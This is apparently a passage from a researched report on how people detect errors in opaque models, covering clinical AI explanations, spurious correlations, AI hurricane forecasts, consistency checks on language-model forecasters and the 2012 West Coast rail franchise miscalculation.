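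People gave the forest's predictions more weight when they saw explanations, and those who saw a local explanation ended up more accurate than those who saw none because the forest was good. Nobody planted a fault in the forest, so the experiment measured how people used advice, not whether they detected errors. If a participant correctly guessed 12 but a bug made the forest predict 4, the weight of 0.42 without an explanation would give a revised guess of 8.6, and the weight of 0.56 with one would give 7.5. The explanation would have increased the error from 3.4 points to 4.5. The exact weights are uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

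For a master's thesis, *Should a machine be trusted?*, Jenytin (2021) ran a similar trial with a real forecasting problem. Non-experts predicted the use of intensive-care beds with help from an automated system. Two of the three kinds of explanation slightly raised people's reported trust, and the third lowered it. People with explanations switched to the system's prediction slightly less often than people without them, but the difference was not significant. Jenytin suggests that the explanations may have had so little influence because the task was more complicated than those in earlier experiments.

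### Heatmaps that pointed at the fault

In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect professionals from a faulty model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model, and some with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

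Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common at that age but has nothing to do with pneumonia. Although the heatmap showed this flaw, clinicians' accuracy still fell by most of the amount it fell without the heatmap. The small improvement could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may therefore have helped somewhat, but they almost certainly did not prevent the entire loss of accuracy.

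According to Jabbour, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies. A doctor would have to notice that the colour was on bone, work out that the model was responding to age, and then discount its prediction. The clinicians had only a few cases to learn this from, and they were answering an online survey instead of treating patients they knew.

Later evidence from medicine is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviews (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), however, reports a benefit from explanations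 that resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations of the particular image than with comparisons to typical examples. As in the student-grade experiment, some of these gains may have come from following a good model more closely.

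It also matters who reads the explanation, though the evidence conflicts on how. A study by Gaube and colleagues found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin conditions, and found that written reasons from a language model made lay people rely too much on the AI. The 2025 version described the physicians as resilient, but according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found that the same explanations harmed the physicians' diagnoses.

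Inexperienced users could well gain the most when a model is right and lose the most when it is wrong. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu similarly says that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the easiest to mislead. A simple confidence score can also mislead users. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment with 28 health professionals in which high scores increased trust but also overreliance, and diagnoses became less accurate.

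### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw cases in which the model used the shortcut, but someone who inspects a model before use may never see one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image models they had deliberately made faulty.

A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that has no real connection to what the model is meant to predict. For example, the researchers added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. A model trained to estimate bone age could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. The researchers classed a model as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays made it predict "before puberty" more than 85% of the time.

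When the researchers applied the heatmap methods to X-rays with the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it. On X-rays without the tag, the heatmaps gave no reliable sign of a fault. A blurred background, which the researchers used as another spurious signal, was hard to find even for someone looking for it. The methods also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not depend on it, so an inspector who relied on them would reject some good models.

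Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants that the model might depend on a spurious signal. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
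|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A concept test measures how much a prediction depends on an idea someone chose beforehand, such as stripes or a tag. Only people who had both the warning and the concept test rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for.

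The median ratings suggest that explanations helped slightly. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept tests rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two the same. But the faulty model's rating of 3 still meant "undecided", and an undecided inspector may well approve the model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unsuspected spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation methods do this. A good score would mean that an explanation contains evidence of the fault, but Jabbour's clinicians were shown such evidence and mostly did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that their results may not carry over from images to time series, the kind of data behind most sales forecasts.

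### Can the user check the answer?

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations often disappoint because an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI reports that there is a way through, a person has to either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds. But if that route runs through a wall, the person still doesn't know whether there is another way out.

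Being able to verify answers can make a person and a model better together than either is alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Let the model be right with probability a and the person with probability h. A person who can always tell whether the model is right will accept its correct answers and work out the rest alone, so the pair is right with probability

a + (1 − a) × h

With a = 0.8 and h = 0.7, that comes to 0.94, assuming the cases the model gets wrong are no harder than usual for the person. Someone who can't verify anything does best by always following the model, and is right 80% of the time.

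Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. All five in which the explanation allowed verification showed complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24, including the apartment-price study, clearly did. In three of the 24, people and AI together did beat either alone, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory, but they decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so the list is not a strong test of it.

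In a newer experiment with a similar result, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations built around extracts from the evidence did not increase overreliance on wrong fact-checking advice compared with no explanation. Earlier studies had found that fluent summaries could mislead people. The paper warns that selectively chosen extracts could still mislead readers.

Forecasts are hard to verify in this sense because nobody can confirm a forecast of 600 tubs until the week is over, but the planner can verify some of the facts behind it. The explanation "No promotion: −40" helps because anyone can look up whether there is a promotion. "Bathrooms: +$525,000" is harder to use because it calls for a judgement about value.

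Fok and Weld accept that an attribution can sometimes expose a glaring flaw, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They give two reasons why this is rare. A model can reach a wrong answer for a credible reason. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and a user who spots the bad reason may then reject the correct answer.

Fok and Weld's theory implies that an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less than most researchers assume, at least for a single decision. If an AI found a route by guesswork and drew it afterwards, the user could still check the route. But developers who want to know whether a model will work on new cases need to know what it really computes, and Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations may help with that.

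### Readable models or tested ones?

Rudin doubts that post-hoc explanations help developers much either. When a black box behaves oddly, developers have to troubleshoot both the model and its explanation, because the oddity may come from the explanation. Rudin therefore wants high-stakes decisions to rest on interpretable models, which people can read directly. Such models would also make it easier to add outside knowledge. For example, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the factor is missing. They would see that it was if they could read the model.

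In *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that tested accuracy matters more than understanding when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories have also done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

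On this view, an explanation that makes sense is weak evidence that a model works. London would have developers test a model on several sets of data, compare it with standard care in trials, restrict it to the tasks it has passed, and keep auditing it in use. London calls a general preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance that some other benefit offsets any loss of accuracy. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, takes a middle position, finding a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

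Both sides of this debate can cite one well-known case. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals usually send such patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowers their risk. A doctor who sent them home because of the low rating could kill them. Caruana and colleagues chose a less accurate but more transparent model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

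London replies that the network was right about who would die under the usual treatment, and would be wrong only as a guide to who needs treatment. London's remedy is to decide what a model is for and test it for that purpose. But a test on past hospital records would not have revealed the danger, because the records contain the same pattern. Somebody had to notice the asthma effect, or think of it unprompted, to know that a different test was needed. A trial on new patients might have exposed the problem, at some risk to them.

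The two positions conflict less if interpretable models are just as accurate, and Rudin maintains that they often are. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or past purchases, simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally well. Rudin reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved accuracy significantly. Interpretable models did help people find errors in that project, but those people were specialists who were looking for them.

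### The price of a one-sentence policy

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured in dollars the accuracy gap between two ways of choosing who should get a discount offer. One was the most profitable black box Zhang could build, which used a neural network. The other was the most profitable rule that a sales assistant could state in one sentence, with up to three conditions about past spending. The data came from an experiment with 176,961 households in December 2003, in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount to a random selection of them.

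The black box earned 61 cents more per customer than mailing everyone, and the one-sentence rule earned 38 cents more. The rule therefore earned 23 cents, or 7.5%, less per customer than the black box.

This estimate comes from one campaign by one retailer, and the one-sentence limit is much stricter than anything Rudin asks for. An interpretable model with ten rules might have closed some of the gap. Zhang also found that fitting the sentence directly to the data is more profitable than building the black box first and then approximating it with a sentence, which supports Rudin's approach.

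The comparison also assumes that both policies work as intended. Suppose an unnoticed fault would cut the black box's profit by 30% and is present a quarter of the time. The average loss would be 0.25 × 30% = 7.5%, erasing the black box's advantage. This holds only if people would catch the same fault in the one-sentence policy, and the apartment-price experiments provide little evidence that they would.

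## How can users check a forecast when nobody can read the model?

Hardly anyone, even among its builders, can read a model with billions of weights. Users can still check whether its earlier forecasts came true, whether another model agrees, whether its forecasts describe something physically possible, and whether they contradict each other. Each check catches some errors, but a forecast can pass all four and still be badly wrong. AI weather models and language-model forecasters are good test cases because both are accurate and opaque. Unlike conventional weather models, AI weather models don't solve the equations of physics. Language-model forecasters use models such as GPT and Claude to research a question and estimate the probability of an event, such as a party winning an election.

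### Keeping score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, a user groups past forecasts with similar probabilities and counts how many in each group came true.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast very useful. In a town where half of all days are wet, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

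Suppose a weather service forecasts 80% on ten days, eight of which turn out wet. Its score for those days is

(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16

It forecasts 20% on ten other days, of which two are wet. By symmetry, these forecasts also score 0.16. The table compares this forecaster with two others over the same 20 days.

| Forecaster | Forecasts for the two groups of days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
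|---|---|---|---|
| Town average | 50% and 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Weather service | 80% and 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Overconfident rival | 95% and 5% | No | 0.18 |

The rival separates wet days from dry ones as well as the service does, but its probabilities are too extreme. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Murphy's 1973 method, which splits the score into three parts: uncertainty (how variable the outcomes are), reliability (a penalty for poor calibration) and resolution (a credit for telling cases apart). The rival's score is 0.25 + 0.02 − 0.09 = 0.18. A user who knew the three parts could keep the rival's forecasts and make them less extreme.

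A low score can also come from easy questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares language models with a forecaster that gives only the base rate, like the town average in the table. These checks all require many outcomes, as the earlier calculation about hidden biases showed. The score is also an average over past forecasts and does not measure the accuracy of today's.

### What the record shows about AI weather models

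The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days ahead, through 6 September 2026. It predicted storm strength about as well as they did. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report from November, says the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

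Comparing forecasts with outcomes also exposed a serious fault in an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The model predicted storms' paths very well in 2025 but vastly underestimated their strength. Lowry reports that its strength forecasts were worse than assuming the average for past storms. Finding this bias took only the forecasts and measured wind speeds. In August 2026 the developers added a correction to the model's output that cut the error to a third when they tested it on the 2025 storms. Forecasters mostly use the model's ensembles, which are sets of many runs from slightly different starting conditions. The correction did not yet cover these, so anyone relying on them in 2026 still had to allow for the bias.

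Users can learn little about a model from one dramatic success or failure. In *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), the hurricane center's science officer and a DeepMind representative both warn against judging a model by a single storm.

### Asking a second model

Users can compare a forecast with another model's before they know the outcome. The center's forecasters look at several AI and physics-based models and blend the best. One of their tools, HCCA, combines models automatically and corrects for their recent biases. In early September it predicted storm strength best, ahead of DeepMind.

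When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) describes how conventional, physics-based models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana in October, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where it made landfall. A forecaster who treated the conventional models as the standard would have made DeepMind's forecast worse by adjusting it to match them.

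The blizzard that hit the northeastern US in February 2026, leaving 20 inches of snow in New York's Central Park, is harder to interpret. *AI and weather forecasts* (Simon, 2026) reports that the main American physics-based model forecast heavy snow several days ahead, while AI models gave less certain forecasts. But *How AI Beat the Old Guard* (Sutherland, 2026) points out that on 17 February, five days before the snow, the European Centre's AI model showed a significant snowfall around New York and its physics-based model showed no storm. Both accounts can be true because they compare different models. Anyone who compared an AI model with a physics-based one that week could have seen a disagreement, but which kind of model looked better depended on the pair they chose.

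Agreement between models is reassuring only if one could be wrong while the others were right. Every weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and a forecaster quoted by the South Florida Sun Sentinel (2026) explains that most AI models take theirs from the European Centre. An error in that estimate would affect all of them. Suppose two models each miss one major storm in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same storm 1% of the time. If half of each model's misses come from shared starting data, both miss it about 5% of the time, and a user who saw them agree would be more confident than they should be. AI models are also not wholly independent of physics-based models, because they learned from data that physics-based models helped produce.

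### How forecasters notice a bad run

The evidence here comes mostly from forecasters' accounts and single storms, not experiments like those on apartment prices. Dan Brown, who runs operations at the hurricane center, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" a storm's path or strength from one run to the next. Forecasters compare each run with earlier ones and usually wait to see whether a shift lasts before they change the official forecast much.

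A sudden jump in a forecast is a reason to check it again, but only weak evidence that the forecast is bad. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's predicted path jumped around while the center moved its forecast steadily east. DeepMind still had the smallest path errors overall, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who analysed the storm, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner. Local 10 reports that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that moves every six hours.

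Steady forecasts can also be a sign of a fault. If a data feed froze, every run would start from the same old observations, and the forecasts might hardly change. Forecasters can catch this by comparing the forecasts with new observations of the storm. Brown points out that specialists look at live aircraft and satellite data, which an algorithm's map of probable paths leaves out. If yesterday's run predicted that the storm would now be 100 miles from where an aircraft has just found it, the rest of that run deserves less weight.

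Even experts find the AI models awkward to use. Franklin called DeepMind's model harder to use than the main physics-based models, although his analysis had ranked it first for the 2025 season. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, told KJZZ that not knowing why the model gets the right answer was uncomfortable.

### Breaking the laws of physics

A physics-based weather model calculates each step from equations for heat, moisture and motion. Most AI weather models don't, so their forecasts may break physical laws, and users can check for this.

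Suppose a forecast's maps for one region show that the air now holds enough water for 30 mm of rain, winds will bring in a net 10 mm, and evaporation will add 2 mm. By these figures, at most 42 mm of rain can fall. If the same forecast predicts 60 mm, the user knows before any rain falls that something in it is wrong. The user doesn't know which map is wrong, and someone who saw only the rain map could not have made this check.

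A forecast that passes a test of physical consistency may still be wrong. The AI forecasts that drifted to June temperatures in January because of a wrong date could have passed, since real June weather is also physically consistent.

Forecasts of unprecedented storms are harder to check. Simon describes University of Chicago research that found AI models might fail to predict "gray swans", severe events that are foreseeable but have little precedent in the weather record. A forecast that underestimated the strength of such a storm would still look physically plausible, and the model's score on ordinary storms wouldn't reveal the error. A physics-based model is probably the most useful check here, because its equations don't depend on records of similar storms.

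There is some dispute over how far this weakness extends. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, argues that AI struggles with sudden strengthening because global weather records are too coarse and direct measurements over the open ocean are sparse. Kieu cites Hurricane Polo, which went from a tropical storm to the top category in 24 hours in September 2026. Yet DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly, about three days before it struck Jamaica in 2025 as one of the most intense Atlantic hurricanes on record. So AI models can predict at least some very rare storms, though one success doesn't show how many others they would miss.

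### Two probabilities that can't both be right

Users can catch some errors in an election forecast by checking whether it obeys the laws of probability. Suppose a user asks a language model about a party's chances, and it gives the party a 60% chance of winning. In a separate conversation, it gives the same party a 55% chance of not winning. These add up to 115% instead of 100%, so the user knows months before the vote that at least one is wrong. The user can't tell from this which one is wrong, or whether both are.

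Someone who trusted both of these contradictory numbers would lose money betting on them. They would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the party wins and 55p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. In total, they would spend £1.15 and get back £1, whatever the result.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit for someone betting against the forecaster in a certain kind of market is

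V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is 0 when p and q add up to 1. The researchers counted a V of 0.01 or more as a failure, and forecasts of 50% and 60% produce roughly 0.01. The pair above gives 0.023. They tested ten rules, including these four, shown with made-up examples of failures.

| Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 60% that a party wins, 55% that it doesn't |
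| The same question in other words gets the same answer | 30% that a law passes, 45% that parliament approves it |
| An event can't be likelier than something it guarantees | 50% for winning by at least 5 points, 40% for winning by at least 1 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, is the chance of both | 50% for A, 40% for B if A happens, 35% for both |

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed the first rule 58% of the time on questions from forecasting websites.

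### Do current models still contradict themselves?

Users can check whether probabilities that should add up to 100% actually do. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models this way in October. They mostly passed, with a typical total within 2 points of 100% for every model.

Potash also set a harder test, in which the models had to work through something they could not observe directly. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model has to judge from past reports which kind the local Gazette is. The correct chance that the Gazette is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if it is and a 37.4% chance if it isn't, so the overall chance is

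0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these numbers separately and checked whether a model's direct answer matched the one its other answers implied. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were much less consistent. Some contradictions depended on the wording of the question, and averaging several answers would reduce those. Others persisted across wordings, so a user who asked again would see the same contradiction and might mistake it for a firm opinion. Longer reasoning did not make the answers more consistent.

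Forecasts seem to be less consistent on real forecasting questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, an older model, with web search. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but they missed that total by about 22 percentage points (the root of the average squared gap, which gives large misses extra weight). Potash's models were given all the evidence, whereas GPT-5.1 ran a new search for each question and may have found different articles each time. A user who relies on a system that searches the web therefore still has reason to also ask how likely the event is not to happen.

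### Consistent and wrong

If a party's real chance of winning is 10%, forecasts of 60% that it wins and 40% that it doesn't add up to 100%, but both are off by 50 points. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass several of their consistency tests. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives a similar example for questions with three possible answers: a system that always gives each answer a one-in-three chance of being right and a two-in-three chance of being wrong never contradicts itself, but its forecasts don't show which answer is more likely.

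Removing a contradiction may not help either. Yuan and colleagues imagine forecasts of 40% for a candidate winning by at least 1 point and 50% for winning by at least 5. Changing both to 45% makes them consistent. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change made it less accurate. In their tests, an untrained language model that reconciled related forecasts removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

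Consistency is more useful for identifying which answers to doubt. Within each of Potash's seven models, answers with large contradictions had between two and five times the error of consistent ones. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters who did well on the rule about A and B also tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on that set and −0.36 on another, so passing this test, the easiest to run, is poor evidence of accuracy. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation.

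### Do the stated reasons explain the number?

Language models can give reasons for a forecast in ordinary sentences. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* calls this useful for persuading decision-makers. For detecting errors, it matters whether those reasons accurately describe how the model produced the forecast.

Users have some reason to doubt a forecaster's explanation, because it may be written after the forecast. Yuan and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to fill in a form that listed the probability first and the explanation second. If the model followed that order, it wrote the explanation after the probability, though it may have done some reasoning before giving the number.

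The reasons a model gives for its forecasts can contain useful information. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to read a group of related forecasts, with the reasons for each, and revise them. The revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3% with the reasons included and by 2.7% without them. A person could also compare the reasons and notice, for instance, that one forecast relies on a poll that another overlooks. But even reasons that contain good evidence may not be what led the model to its forecast.

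One of Potash's items shows that a model's answer may not follow from the figures it gives. The question was how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, which is the success rate among slowly charged batteries and doesn't account for the production lines. In separate questions, the same model gave every figure needed to reach the correct answer, 60.5%. A user who took those figures as the model's reasons would have found nothing wrong with them, and would have had to do the multiplication to see that the answer hadn't come from them.

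Users can run a rough test of a system's explanation for its forecast. If the system cites a poll as its main reason for 60%, users can reverse the poll's result in the question, tell the system to use only the information supplied, and ask again. If the forecast barely moves, the poll probably wasn't the reason. Each version needs several tries because answers also change with the wording. If the forecast does move, the poll mattered, but the explanation may still be incomplete. LIME similarly changes a model's inputs to see how its output changes.

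### When the system forecasts as well as the best people

Language-model forecasters have improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting website Metaculus. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935), though individual professionals still took the top four places. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

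The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports similar results against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, although the institute last collected their predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the conclusion. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, and it admits that its own sample is small. It also objects that an AI's forecasts will move whenever the market does if the AI relies on market prices. *The copier line*, a critical analysis of the same benchmark, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown. A user who checks an AI forecast against a betting market may therefore be comparing the market price with a slightly less accurate copy of it.

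Consistency checks also find less as models improve. Potash's results can be used to calculate how much of each model's total error was in answers with large contradictions, meaning gaps of roughly 12 percentage points or more when the probabilities are near 50%.

| Model | Answers with large contradictions, out of 130 | Their share of the model's total error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 44% |
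| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 3% |

A user who caught and corrected every large contradiction would remove nearly half of Gemini's error but almost none of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Some of the remaining error comes from how the models turned words like "usually" into numbers, and no consistency check would find that error.

An ordinary user who has only a hunch that such a system is wrong should probably defer to it, but can do better by checking facts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI agents can't always read web pages that people can, and are sometimes overconfident. A user can open the page that decides the question and see whether the system read it, or check that it used the right deadline. The user may also know something that isn't online, such as a promotion that a planner heard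 about by phone.

Users should be most careful with questions unlike those in the system's track record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a change in policy would affect crime, and that experts thought they were still behind the best human forecasters. AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself, as have human experts. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. Comparing the AI with the best human forecasters would not have exposed that error, because both made it. Nobody yet has a record of how well these systems forecast decades ahead.

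## How were errors in working systems found, and what did they cost?

People other than those who act on a system's numbers sometimes find its errors. Consultants found an error in a British rail competition while helping the government prepare for a lawsuit. Researchers with access to hospital records found that a sepsis warning system performed much worse than its maker had reported, and economists who reran another team's analysis found bad data behind a widely used climate projection. The property company Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars on houses it had overpaid for, but it is still unclear how much a fault in its model contributed.

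### A rail loan in the wrong pounds

In August 2012 the UK's Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would replace Virgin as the train operator on the InterCity West Coast line between London and Glasgow. According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), FirstGroup had offered the government payments worth £5.5 billion, which was £600 million more than Virgin had offered. A company can win a franchise by promising too much, then abandon it when the money runs out. The department could therefore require a bidder's parent company to commit a subordinated loan to cover the train operator's losses if revenue fell short.

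To set the size of the loan, staff used a program called the GDP Resilience Model. It tested a bid against 500 scenarios of economic growth and counted how many ended with the operator defaulting. The department wanted defaults in no more than 4.4% of scenarios, and a bid that exceeded this needed a loan large enough to bring the rate down. Staff had built the model to test a scheme for compensating operators when the economy did badly, and they reused it because they had no time to build another.

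The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), led by the businessman Sam Laidlaw, a member of the department's board, explains what went wrong. The amounts that went into the model were nominal, meaning the pounds of each future year. The model converted them to real terms, which here meant 2010 prices, and never converted the results back. Staff read the results as nominal, so the loans looked smaller than they should have been. The missing step was

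nominal amount = real amount × (1 + inflation)^years

At 3% inflation, a loss of £100 million in 2010 prices that occurred in 2022 would come to 100 × 1.03¹² ≈ £143 million.

The department calculated a loan of £252 million for FirstGroup. The National Audit Office puts the corrected figure at around £355 million, or 41% more. The Laidlaw Inquiry says the loans were understated by nearly 50%, and that the size of the gap depends heavily on when the losses fall. One of the inquiry's formal findings describes the mix-up the wrong way round, which suggests the two kinds of figure are easy to confuse.

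A second problem was that the department used two different values for the elasticity, which measures how strongly passenger demand responds to the economy. It used 1.8 to adjust the bidders' revenue forecasts and 1.4 to calculate the loans. If GDP is 5% lower than expected, an elasticity of 1.4 implies 6.9% less demand (0.95^1.4 ≈ 0.931) and an elasticity of 1.8 implies 8.8% less. If the department had used 1.8 in the loan model too, some loans would have been two to three times as large. With the loans it asked for, about 30% of the scenarios could have ended in default. The figure of 1.4 came from newer guidance that the department later adopted, so it may well have been the better number.

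### Who could have seen the rail error?

The department never gave bidders the model because it worried that they would challenge the model's simplifications, and it did not want to share its assumptions about how operators behave. Instead, it gave them a one-page table of likely loan sizes, called the ready reckoner. Staff had calibrated the table with the same model, so it was also in 2010 prices, and a bidder who compared the table with the model would have found that they roughly agreed.

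Department staff could open the model, but the Laidlaw Inquiry found no record that anyone had audited it. In July 2012 the Major Projects Authority, a government body that reviews large projects, spent three days examining the competition and rated it green. The review was not meant to check the calculations, but according to the National Audit Office, senior managers still took comfort from it.

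Virgin wrote to the department several times that summer to complain about the process, and sued on 28 August. If it had accepted defeat, the department would probably have signed the contract the next day, as planned. To prepare its defence, the department hired the accountancy firm PwC, whose work revealed the error, and on 3 October the government cancelled the competition. By then the wrong figures had been in the bidders' guidance for a little over seven months, since 24 February.

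Secrecy probably delayed the discovery. With the model, bidders could have noticed that amounts went in at future prices and came out at 2010 prices, even though, as the inquiry points out, they could not have predicted their loans without knowing how the department would adjust their revenue forecasts. Virgin had analysts who could have checked this and a strong reason to do so. FirstGroup, which stood to pay more, had less reason to point it out.

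The official estimates of the cost mostly concern the cancellation:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Running the competition | £1.9 million |
| Preparing to defend the lawsuit | £2.7 million |
| Advisers for the reviews afterwards | £4.3 million |
| Reimbursing the four bidders | £40 million |

The last figure is a government estimate reported in BBC News' *West Coast Main Line fiasco 'to cost taxpayer'* (2012). The Public Accounts Committee's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* (2013) puts the direct cost at £50 million at least, not counting delays to investment in the line. The committee adds that the department had tried to save money, for example by not hiring outside financial advisers.

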